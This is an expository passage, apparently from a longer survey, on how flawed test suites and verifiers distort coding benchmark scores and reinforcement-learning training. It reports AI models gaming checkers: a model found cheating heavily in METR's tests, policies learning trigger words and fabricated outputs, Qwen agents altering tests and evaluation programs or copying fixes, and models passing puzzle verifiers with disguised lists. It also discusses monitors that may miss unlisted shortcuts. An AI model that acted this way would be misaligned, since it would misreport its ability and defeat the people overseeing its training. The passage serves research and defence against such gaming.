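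### What "tests accept wrong patches" can mean

Test suites for short exercises mostly err by accepting wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the original MBPP tests accept 15.3% of the base-model programs that the extended tests reject, though only about half of such apparent false positives are actually wrong. For larger software, published rates of wrong patches range from under 1% to over half, partly because studies count different things.

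Rajan had a model look for patches that pass a task's tests without solving its issue, then ran each passing patch beside the reference fix to see whether they behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 found such patches for 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%). The stronger Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8% of tasks, averaged over three runs. Both models saw part of the reference fix. When Rajan withheld it from Sonnet 5.5, the figure fell to 32.0%.

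An earlier version of Rajan's paper gave 28.6% for Sonnet 4. Rajan corrected this after finding that the supposedly wrong patches on three of the 14 tasks were the reference fix under another description. Gupta and Joshi still cite 28.5%. The 14 tasks come from only two projects. The rates are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 if we count only differences on inputs that the issue describes.

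These rates describe what a determined search can find. They don't reveal how often ordinary attempts pass by mistake, for which somebody has to examine the passes:

| Source of the patches | Counted out of | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search by Sonnet 4, SWE-bench Verified | 49 tasks | 22.4% |
| Search by Sonnet 5.5, SWE-bench Verified | 49 tasks | 57.8% |
| Attempts by a 9-billion-parameter model, SWE-Gym | 1,854 passing patches | 26.1% |
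| Training data for a coding agent, SWE-smith | 873 passing patches | 6.9% |
| Five leading models, DeepSWE 1.1 | 1,344 passing patches | 0.9% |

The first two and last two rows come from Rajan, and the third comes from Zhang and colleagues. DeepSWE 1.1 is a benchmark that shares its name with Together AI's model.

Much of the spread in error rates comes from how strictly the auditors decide that a patch is wrong. Of the 873 SWE-smith patches, all textually different from the reference fix, 530 behaved differently from it on some input, and 169 did so on an input the issue describes. A model reviewer called 60 of those 169 wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. On DeepSWE 1.1, Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if running it showed a difference on a stated requirement and three model verdicts went against it. Rajan's 0.9% is a lower bound. TestJack, another audit, used different models and a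 different rule, and refuted 43.5% of the DeepSWE passes it examined. No person labeled any of the cases in the SWE-smith audit or in Rajan's DeepSWE audit.

Tests from real projects can reject correct work as well as accept incorrect work. In Zhang and colleagues' audit of SWE-Gym, 55% of 2,001 tasks had tests that reject correct work, and a recheck of 79 tasks they had cleared found two more.

When a model writes the tests, the main problem can be that they reject correct code. Rajan asked a model to write new tests that would catch the wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference fix because of faults such as wrong import paths. Running every new test on the reference fix filters these out, but some of the remaining tests also pass on the wrong patch, so they don't catch it. In one run, a model judge declared seven of eight faulty tasks repaired,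 but execution confirmed only one.

### From a pass rate to a true rate

With both error rates in hand, an evaluator can correct a benchmark score. Let $p$ be the pass rate and $t$ the true rate, the share of attempts that are correct. Passes come from correct attempts that the checker accepts and wrong attempts that it also accepts:

$$p=\text{TPR}\cdot t+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-t)$$

Solving for $t$ gives

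$$t=\frac{p-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a system passes 60% of its tasks, and the checker accepts 25% of wrong work and 95% of correct work. Then

$$t=\frac{0.60-0.25}{0.95-0.25}=\frac{0.35}{0.70}=0.50$$

The correction divides by $J$, so it magnifies errors in its inputs more when the checker's verdict is a weaker indicator of correctness. If the false-positive rate were 20% instead of 25%, the true rate would be 53%, and at 30% it would be 46%. A pass rate below the false-positive rate would give a negative true rate, which means the error rates don't apply to that system.

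FPR is a share of wrong attempts, but the percentages in the table of wrong patches are shares of tasks or of passes, so none of them can be used in this formula. To convert a share of passes to an FPR, an auditor also needs to know how many wrong attempts the checker rejected.

If a checker has the same error rates on two systems, their true rates differ by the gap in their pass rates divided by $J$. With $J$ at 0.70, a 7-point lead in pass rate means a 10-point lead in true rate. The order stays the same, which is why some people tolerate a flawed benchmark for ranking models. But systems don't always make the same kinds of mistake, so the checker's error rates can differ between them. Suppose a rival passes 57% of the tasks, and the checker accepts 10% of its wrong attempts instead of 25%. The rival's true rate is 0.47/0.85, or 55%, so it is the better system despite its lower pass rate.

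### Retrying until something passes

Developers often let a system try a task repeatedly and keep the first attempt that passes. With a checker that never accepts wrong work, this can turn a 5% success rate into near certainty. False positives limit this gain, because the first attempt to pass is only as likely to be correct as any other passing attempt on that task. More tries therefore make a pass more likely, but don't make it more likely that the passing attempt is correct.

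On a task where 5% of attempts are correct, and the checker still wrongly rejects 5% of correct work, the chances are:

| Attempts allowed | At least one passes, with 5% false positives | The kept attempt is correct, with 5% false positives | The kept attempt is correct, with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 63% | 32% | 39% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% | 91% |
| 200 | nearly 100% | 50% | nearly 100% |

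After about 50 attempts, the imperfect checker has almost always accepted an answer, and half the time that answer is wrong. Zhang credits this limit on accuracy to work by Stroebl and colleagues in 2024, and notes that more computing does not raise it. The checker's false negatives only slow the search down.

Easy tasks pass early, when most passes are sound, so further attempts add passes mainly on hard tasks, where a pass is least reliable. If a policy never solves a task correctly but sometimes writes a plausible wrong program that the checker always accepts, it will eventually submit that program and pass. A better final check raises the limit that these false passes place on accuracy, which more attempts with the same check cannot do.

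### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. When scores are that high, correct solutions that the tests wrongly reject can make up much of the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

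The 59.4% of the 138 tasks found to be flawed comes to 82 tasks. OpenAI picked the 138 because they were hard to solve, so that rate can't be applied to the rest of the benchmark. Still, the 82 alone are already 16.4% of all 500 tasks, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates are flawed. The other 418 tasks, or 83.6%, have no known flaw, and that share is only a little above the best score at the time.

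In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails before any test runs. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered features the task didn't describe. For example, one pull request had fixed three separate problems, but the task described only one of them.

Some models passed such tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning referred to a later release of the software that included it. Someone auditing the checker would find nothing wrong with the verdict, because the patch does what the tests require, but the score still reflects what the model had seen in training.

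OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same scrutiny, so OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken may be too low.

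The engineers were more than twice as likely to name weak tests as a task's main fault, at 9.4% of the benchmark compared with 4.1%. Weak tests raise scores, while overly strict tests lower them. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Removing the 200 tasks that the agents and researcher rejected would leave 531, so at least 56 of the passes were on tasks they considered broken. A pass on a broken task could come from an incomplete fix, a remembered fix or a lucky guess about an unstated requirement.

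*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes another automated audit of the benchmark, which flagged 387 of the 731 tasks for engineers to revise. Rajan puts the total labor for the repair at 404 engineer-hours and reports finding wrong patches that still pass on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version.

### One run, three time horizons

An evaluator also has to decide how to score an attempt that passes by cheating. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, faced this decision when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). The model had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before METR could publish it.

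METR summarizes a model's ability as a *time horizon*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that it gave the model over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimated the length of task that the model completes half the time. The answer depended on what METR did with the cheating attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon |
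|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

Each rule makes an assumption that METR couldn't check. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which is too harsh if it cheated only because that was quicker. Counting it as a success treats finding a loophole as equal to doing the work. Discarding it avoids both assumptions but removes data from some of the most informative tasks. R&D World reports that the 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, or from under two working days to more than five working years.

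METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The formula for the true rate would not help, because it needs a stable false-positive rate, and that rate changes with how often the model cheats and how often someone notices. The 11.3-hour figure is at least usable as a description of honest completions under METR's rules. Anyone who quotes a single time horizon for this model should also give the rule that produced it.

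### Whether maintainers would merge the patch

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it is correct. METR (2026) studied patches that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder reports that four programmers who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 of these patches. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

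Maintainers are an imperfect reference because they disagree with one another and reject some human work too. METR therefore included human-written patches in the blind review, according to LeadDev, and adjusted its estimate for this noise. A maintainer may also reject a patch that fixes the issue because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. The tests were never meant to detect those problems, so even the adjusted result does not mean that the tests have a 50% error rate.

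The agents also had no chance to revise their patches in response to comments, as human contributors usually do, and METR warns against reading its result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The result does show that if an agent from that period passed 60% of the tasks, the projects' maintainers would not have had 60% of their issues ready to close, although that is the most natural reading of the score.

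## Training against a checker that makes mistakes

An evaluator who knows a checker's error rates can correct a pass rate afterwards. In training, every verdict changes the policy as it arrives, so analyzing wrong verdicts requires working out which behavior they encourage or discourage.

Let $a$ be the false-positive rate and $b$ the false-negative rate, and let $z$ be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. A correct attempt passes with probability $1-b$ and a wrong one with probability $a$, so the expected reward is

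$$E[r \mid z] = a + (1-a-b)\,z$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, correct attempts earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1. The difference is 0.7, which is the Youden index $J = 1-a-b$, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. The offset $a$ included in both averages has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from every reward.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation $s$ of the rewards, so in a large group the average advantage of a correct attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/s$. If a quarter of attempts are correct, this gap is 2.31 with a perfect checker and 1.57 with this one, or about two thirds as large. If only 2% are correct, the gap falls from 7.14 to 2.20, less than a third of its size with a perfect checker. Most passes on such a task are false positives, which raise the standard deviation without giving the policy any useful information.

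### When noise only slows training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this gap into a prediction about whole training runs. Let $w$ be the share of a policy's attempts at a task that are wrong, and $\eta$ the learning rate. In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

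Every factor on the right-hand side except $J$ is positive as long as the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of $J$ determines whether training favors correct or wrong attempts. Wrong attempts disappear if $J$ is positive, and correct ones disappear if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, the proportions change only by chance. As long as $J$ is positive, its size affects only the speed of training. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a checker with $J = 0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. On hard tasks, the standard deviation can make the delay longer.

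The prediction depends on the assumption that the checker's chance of error on an attempt depends only on whether the attempt is correct. Training must also take small steps and use fresh attempts from the current policy, the policy must already solve the task occasionally, and there must be no penalty for drifting from a reference model. With such a penalty, the share of wrong attempts settles at a level that depends on $J$, and training for longer does not remove this dependence.

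Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by flipping verdicts at random while training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python tasks. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation tasks at the first attempt. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, the results were:

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
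| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| -0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changes where the theory predicts. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so it is unclear whether they would eventually have caught up.

The two rows with $J = 0.3$ show that false positives do more harm than false negatives here. Rad and colleagues connect this to their results about the last stage of training, but those results imply the opposite, because the remaining errors should eventually shrink faster without false negatives. The signal early in training explains the difference better. At 12.8% accuracy, in groups of eight, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong attempts is 0.75 with false negatives alone and 0.60 with false positives alone.

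### Random errors

Policies can learn despite a surprising amount of random noise in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues, in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (2025), reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves $J$ at 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. With 50% reversed, $J$ is zero and the model learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

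In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP coding exercises and tried different ways of reversing test results. In one version, they reversed every result for a whole group of attempts. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average share of tests passed on 90 validation exercises stayed within one point of the noise-free result of 89.0%. With 30% reversed, it was two points below the noise-free result, and from 40% it dropped substantially. These are rough estimates. With 20% reversed, the confidence interval for the difference from the noise-free result runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

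Reversing every verdict in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to 20% of groups, their updates cancel those from another 20% on average, which leaves 60% of the original signal. A group in which every attempt failed becomes one in which every attempt is marked as passed, and it provides no signal in either case.

Flipping the verdict on each attempt independently at a rate of 10% reduced the model's best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while flipping whole groups at the same rate reduced it only to 89.1%. A likely reason is that independent flips can strongly reward wrong attempts on tasks the policy can't yet solve. If all eight attempts in a group are wrong, independent flips at 10% produce at least one false pass 57% of the time, and a lone false pass receives an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

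The training setup also matters. According to Gupta and Joshi, El Mansouri and colleagues found in *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026) that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes over the data, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model and without the usual clipping. Restoring the clipping in a short test recovered about six points, so the setup probably caused some of the loss.

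All these experiments introduce the checker's errors at random. A real test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time, so a policy can learn to write such programs.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

An *exploitable* false positive is one that the policy can learn to produce reliably. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added such errors to an otherwise perfect checker for sums like 332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756. In one experiment, the checker also passed any response that contained a chosen word, even if the answer was wrong.

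The choice of word greatly affected accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that 85.6% of answers were correct after training with the perfect checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model opened its response with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. The word was enough to get the reward, so training put little pressure on the model to improve its arithmetic. With "python", the model wrote a program for the sum and made up the output because it couldn't run the program. In the example above, it answered -33.054 instead of 79.637.

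Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage of the responses that contain the trigger when a perfect checker scores every response. Suppose the trigger is the use of Python. Two of eight attempts at a sum use it and get the wrong answer, while three of the other six are right. A perfect checker would pass only those three, so each Python attempt would get -0.77, and the trigger's conditional advantage would be -0.77. The faulty checker also passes the two Python attempts. Each of them gets +0.77, while the other six average -0.26 because three of them fail. Training therefore moves the policy towards Python and away from the other six as a group, even though they include all the correct attempts.

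Trying many three-token phrases as triggers, the researchers found that the outcome depended mainly on this quantity and on how often the phrase appeared before training:

| Phrase before training | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Usually a plateau | Collapse |
| Rare | Spreads along with correct work, then a plateau | Dies out, with no effect on training |

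Gupta and Joshi report that the policy did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, which they attribute to a low conditional advantage. The average reward may also matter, since once the policy can solve more than half the tasks, exploiting the trigger earns less than solving them legitimately.

The "python" run is strong evidence against judging a checker by $J$ alone. Because the faulty checker still accepted every correct answer, $J$ could fall to zero as the trigger spread but never below it. The theory predicts that, at worst, the model stops improving in this case, but the model collapsed. The theory assumes that all wrong attempts are equally likely to pass, whereas this checker accepted a wrong attempt exactly when it contained the trigger.

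A lower error rate at the start also doesn't guarantee a better result. In another experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Within about 50 steps, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave, and accuracy stopped improving. A stricter checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer led to worse results, especially for one of the two models. This was probably because the one-sided reward taught the policy to aim too high or too low.

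False negatives did less harm, even when they were extreme. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other padded its responses with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a delay. If the checker rejects everything a policy does on some kind of task, the policy can't find a workaround like these and learns nothing from those tasks.

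Egashira and colleagues planted their triggers, but policies have also found errors that nobody planted. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model judge tended to approve any response that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers.

### Training on MBPP's own weak tests

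Ordinary test suites contain many false positives that nobody planted and that no single word triggers. Zhang measured their effect on training in a *preregistered* experiment, with the main predictions and analyses fixed before the data existed.

In the experiment, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct twice on the same 250 MBPP exercises, for 400 GRPO steps each time. One version was rewarded using the original MBPP tests and the other using the tests that MBPP+ adds. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated the pair of runs with five random seeds. Zhang then tested both versions on 292 exercises that neither had trained on, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, and always scored them with the added tests.

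The version rewarded by the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward on the training exercises but scored 0.20 points lower on the unseen ones. The 90% confidence interval for that second difference runs from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 lower, within the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable. Both versions improved on the untrained model by about two points, so the difference isn't small because both runs failed.

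Zhang's audit found that about half of the rewarded programs that failed the added tests were actually wrong. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed the added tests, so all the positive reinforcement went to possibly wrong code. But the share of rewarded attempts that failed the added tests rose only slightly, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

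So the policy kept receiving these rewards, but training did not teach it to produce the errors that earned them. As evidence, Zhang reports that for 9 of the 11 exercises examined, the characteristic wrong output made up at least as large a share of false positives from untrained models as from trained ones. For the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so training had not settled on a single trick. The reason may be that a gap in one exercise's tests is of no use on the next, whereas the word "python" earned the reward on every sum.

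Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and got broadly similar results, then trained both for 800 steps. False positives did not increase in either model. The test was sensitive enough to make this convincing for one model, but for the other it would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

The average may hide some harm. On the 47 unseen MBPP exercises whose original tests were leaky, the first model did 1.6 points worse after training on the original tests. However, Zhang looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, a few exercises account for most of the drop, and one of the other models showed the opposite.

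The experiment is good evidence that weak tests can inflate the training reward without noticeably changing what a small model learns from short exercises. All three models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. A larger model might learn regularities in the tests that these couldn't, and a long task offers more ways to pass the tests without finishing the work.

### "Good enough" and "destructive"

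Plesner and colleagues' title seems to contradict *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), by Zhu and Kang. Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the conflict by pointing out that the two papers studied different errors. Plesner and colleagues flipped verdicts at random, while Zhu and Kang replaced answers in the answer key with wrong answers the model had given.

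The formula for $J$ shows why that is worse. Suppose the answer to a question is 15, the key says 12, and 40% of the model's wrong attempts give 12. The checker rejects every correct attempt, so $b$ is 1. It accepts 40% of the wrong ones, so $a$ is 0.4 and $J$ is -0.4. Training on that question makes the model more likely to answer 12. If the key instead contained a number that the model never produces, $a$ and $J$ would both be zero, every attempt would fail, and the model would learn nothing from the question. A dataset can therefore have an average $J$ well above zero and still contain questions where $J$ is negative.

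The measured losses differ less than the titles suggest. Zhu and Kang's model lost 1.5 points, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, when 10% of the answers in the key were wrong, and 9.8 points when all of them were. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points on one benchmark when they reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. "Destructive" fits Zhu and Kang's heaviest noise better than the 10% case, although they also found that models trained on such keys solved fewer problems than the untrained model when allowed several attempts. "Good enough" holds for errors that change from one encounter to the next, as long as $J$ stays well above zero.

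### Correcting the gradient

If someone has measured $a$ and $b$, training can allow for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. The *backward correction* applies the formula for correcting a pass rate to each reward $r$:

$$\hat r = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, a pass counts as 1.29 and a fail as -0.14. Correct attempts, which pass 80% of the time, then average 1, and wrong attempts, which pass 10% of the time, average 0. With a weak checker, dividing by $J$ makes training unstable. If $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.5$, a pass counts as 6 and a fail as -4, so individual updates vary widely even though the averages are still right.

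The *forward correction* requires only $b$. It multiplies each attempt's contribution to the gradient by $b$ (here 0.2) if it passed and by $b-1$ (here -0.8) if it failed. Correct attempts then get an average weight of $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$, and wrong ones get $0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.7$. Lowering the probability of wrong attempts raises the probability of correct ones, since the probabilities sum to one. To estimate $b$ during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the rejected answers to a small model judge and count how many it accepts.

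Either correction has to come after GRPO's normalization. The backward correction subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another. GRPO's own subtraction and division cancel both, so correcting the rewards before normalization doesn't change the advantages.

Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Egashira and colleagues are skeptical of the correction because they see it as effectively a change in the learning rate. That is fair for purely random errors, which shrink the average update without reversing its direction.

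The corrections are least useful where the errors do the most harm. The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys even with the true error rates, because one average rate can't describe a dataset in which some questions have a negative $J$. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either method against an exploitable false positive. In that case, $a$ changes as the policy changes, so an earlier measurement of it may be out of date.

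### Gains from random rewards

A checker that flips a coin has $J = 0$, and training on its verdicts should achieve nothing. In *Spurious Rewards* (2026), however, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

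Gupta and Joshi set out three competing explanations:

- *Spurious Rewards* itself points to GRPO's clipping, which can make a model's existing habits stronger even when the rewards carry no information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a habit of reasoning in code, which happens to help it with mathematics.
- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) blames training data that contained the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards brought stable gains.
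- *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a signal, and finds gains in models outside the Qwen family too. It attributes them to the strength of the model.

Memorization explains why the gains faded on newer problems, but not why other model families also improved in the third paper. The three papers used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the dispute remains open. Random rewards don't help every Qwen model. Lv and colleagues' model learned nothing at $J = 0$, and Rad and colleagues' model gained 0.6 points.

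An improved score doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the checker. A control run with random rewards shows how much of the gain would have appeared without the checker, and testing on a benchmark published after the model's training data was collected makes memorization unlikely.

### Which errors to repair first

The most urgent errors to fix are false positives that a single habit of the policy can trigger on many tasks. They can ruin a training run even if they are very rare at the start. To find them before training, developers can submit empty answers, bare keywords and nearly correct answers to the checker. They can also take phrases that the untrained policy uses often and test whether responses containing them pass the checker more often than they pass a stronger check.

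The next priority is wrong answer keys, and tests that reject the right program while accepting a common wrong one, because they make $J$ negative on particular tasks. Gupta and Joshi found that only rechecking the answers fixed these errors. Ordinary false negatives are less dangerous, but can often be fixed with little extra compute. In one system in their survey, a small model rechecked every rejected answer, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. That model can also produce false positives, and its developers did not report how many.

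Repairing gaps in individual test suites can usually wait, at least for small models and short exercises. Zhang's audit takes little compute and finds most of the gaps before training. It samples 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counts how many pass the original tests but fail the added ones. These counts predicted where false positives would appear in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 suites would remove about half of the false positives. The main benefit of repair is a training reward that people can trust. Random errors need no repair if $J$ is well above zero and there is computing power to spare.

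Sometimes a trustworthy checker exists but is impractical to run on everything. Egashira and colleagues tried using one for some of the training steps. When they used it for just one step in ten, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing the "python" type of collapse required using it for every second step, and even then the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

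None of this works unless somebody notices the problem during the run. The training reward can't reveal it, since it rises whether the policy is learning the task or the trigger. These records can:

| What to log | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Both error rates, from a stronger check on a sample of current passes and rejections | A trigger that the policy has started to use |
| Accuracy on unseen tasks under the stronger check, beside the training reward | Reward that doesn't correspond to any gain in skill |
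| The share of groups in which every attempt passes | Tasks the policy has mastered, or a checker that now accepts everything |
| Common phrases, lengths and languages among passing attempts | The habit that the checker is rewarding |
| False positives per task | The test suites to repair |
| The last checkpoint as well as the best one, over several seeds | A late collapse that the best score would hide |

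The stronger check should run often in the first hundred steps. In Egashira and colleagues' near-miss experiment, an audit at the start and another at the end would have shown that the checker had failed, but by step 50 the policy had already learned almost everything it could from that checker.

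## Keeping the agent from passing without doing the task

A `sort_list` that drops duplicates can pass weak tests because of an ordinary mistake. Zhang's small models earned many such passes without learning to seek them. An agent that can run commands and edit files has other ways to pass. It can copy a sorting function that somebody else wrote, write a function that recognizes the test lists, or change the program that compares the outputs. Each earns the same reward, but they leave different evidence:

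| How the agent passed | Is the code right? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An honest attempt met weak tests | No | Stronger tests |
| It looked up the solution | Usually | A record of what the agent read |
| It fitted the visible tests | No | Inputs the agent has not seen |
| It altered the checker or the problem | Often not | Grading on an untouched copy |

A copied fix is the hardest shortcut to detect from the verdict, because the verdict is correct. Training on copied fixes still reinforces copying, and benchmark scores that include them overstate what the model can do.

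### How often Qwen's agents took shortcuts

Tests run on the finished code, so they can't show how the agent arrived at it. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team had an automated reviewer go through complete records of a Qwen-Turbo model's attempts at repository tasks. The team had already removed later commits from the repositories' histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed. The reviewer looked for these behaviors:

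| Behavior | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Altering the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

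Only the two kinds of lookup had above-average pass rates. The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that its precautions had made the other shortcuts less effective. That may be so, but an agent may also start altering tests because it is stuck on a hard task, and then its pass rate would be low even if the tampering helped. Comparing attempts at the same task would separate the two explanations and show how strongly GRPO reinforces each behavior.

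### Training with a monitor

The team then trained the model with a monitor that checked the whole record of each attempt, including commands, network accesses, opened and edited files, and the final patch, against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request. A match reduced the reward. Periodically, a reviewing agent read a sample of recent attempts, favoring those that had triggered the monitor or passed. When the reviewing agent found a new recurring trick, the team added it to the list.

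These are average results over SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro, in percent of attempts. The third row is the sum of the first two:

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor ("clean") | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| Passed but triggered the monitor | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| All passes | 68.79 | 61.09 |
| Triggered the monitor, passed or not | 37.76 | 1.31 |

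The ordinary pass rate fell by almost eight points, and it fell on all three benchmarks. A developer who looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

The clean pass rate is harder to interpret, because the same monitor was used both to train the policy and to classify passes as clean. A policy can lower its hack rate by giving up shortcuts or by finding some that aren't on the list. The 20-point gain may also overstate the improvement in skill, because the 40.22% figure counts every flagged pass as a failure, even though the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without a shortcut.

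An independent check would run both models on new tasks of similar difficulty, with hidden tests, no network access, and no copy of the solution on the machine. Reviewers who didn't know which model produced which record would then examine a sample of the passes. If the monitored model still solved about 60% of the tasks and the reviewers found few shortcuts, its clean score would be believable. The other model's result would show how much it could do without shortcuts.

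The monitor needs a separate test. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a simulated file system with planted shortcuts, such as a hidden file that contains the answer. The software flags any read of that file. Running a monitor on the same attempts would show how many uses of the shortcut the monitor misses. This would only cover the kinds of shortcut that someone planted.

### Passing without touching the checker

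*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains labeled eastbound or westbound and must find the rule behind the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." The checker applied the submitted rule to the same trains and compared the results with the correct labels, so an answer that just listed the eastbound trains would pass.

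To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars but kept their colors and other properties. The rule about red cars still works after the renaming, while a list of names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the renamed one.

On 250 of the hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano used a shortcut 184 times and properly solved about 3%. The larger GPT-5 used a shortcut on only four of all 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 mini's shortcuts rose from zero at low reasoning effort to more than 80 at high effort. Some of the disguised lists looked like real rules.

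According to the paper's abstract, shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, such as GPT-5 and Olmo 3. No model in the non-RLVR group used shortcuts, but neither did two of the three Olmo models, and the third used them 13 times. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that RLVR causes shortcuts.

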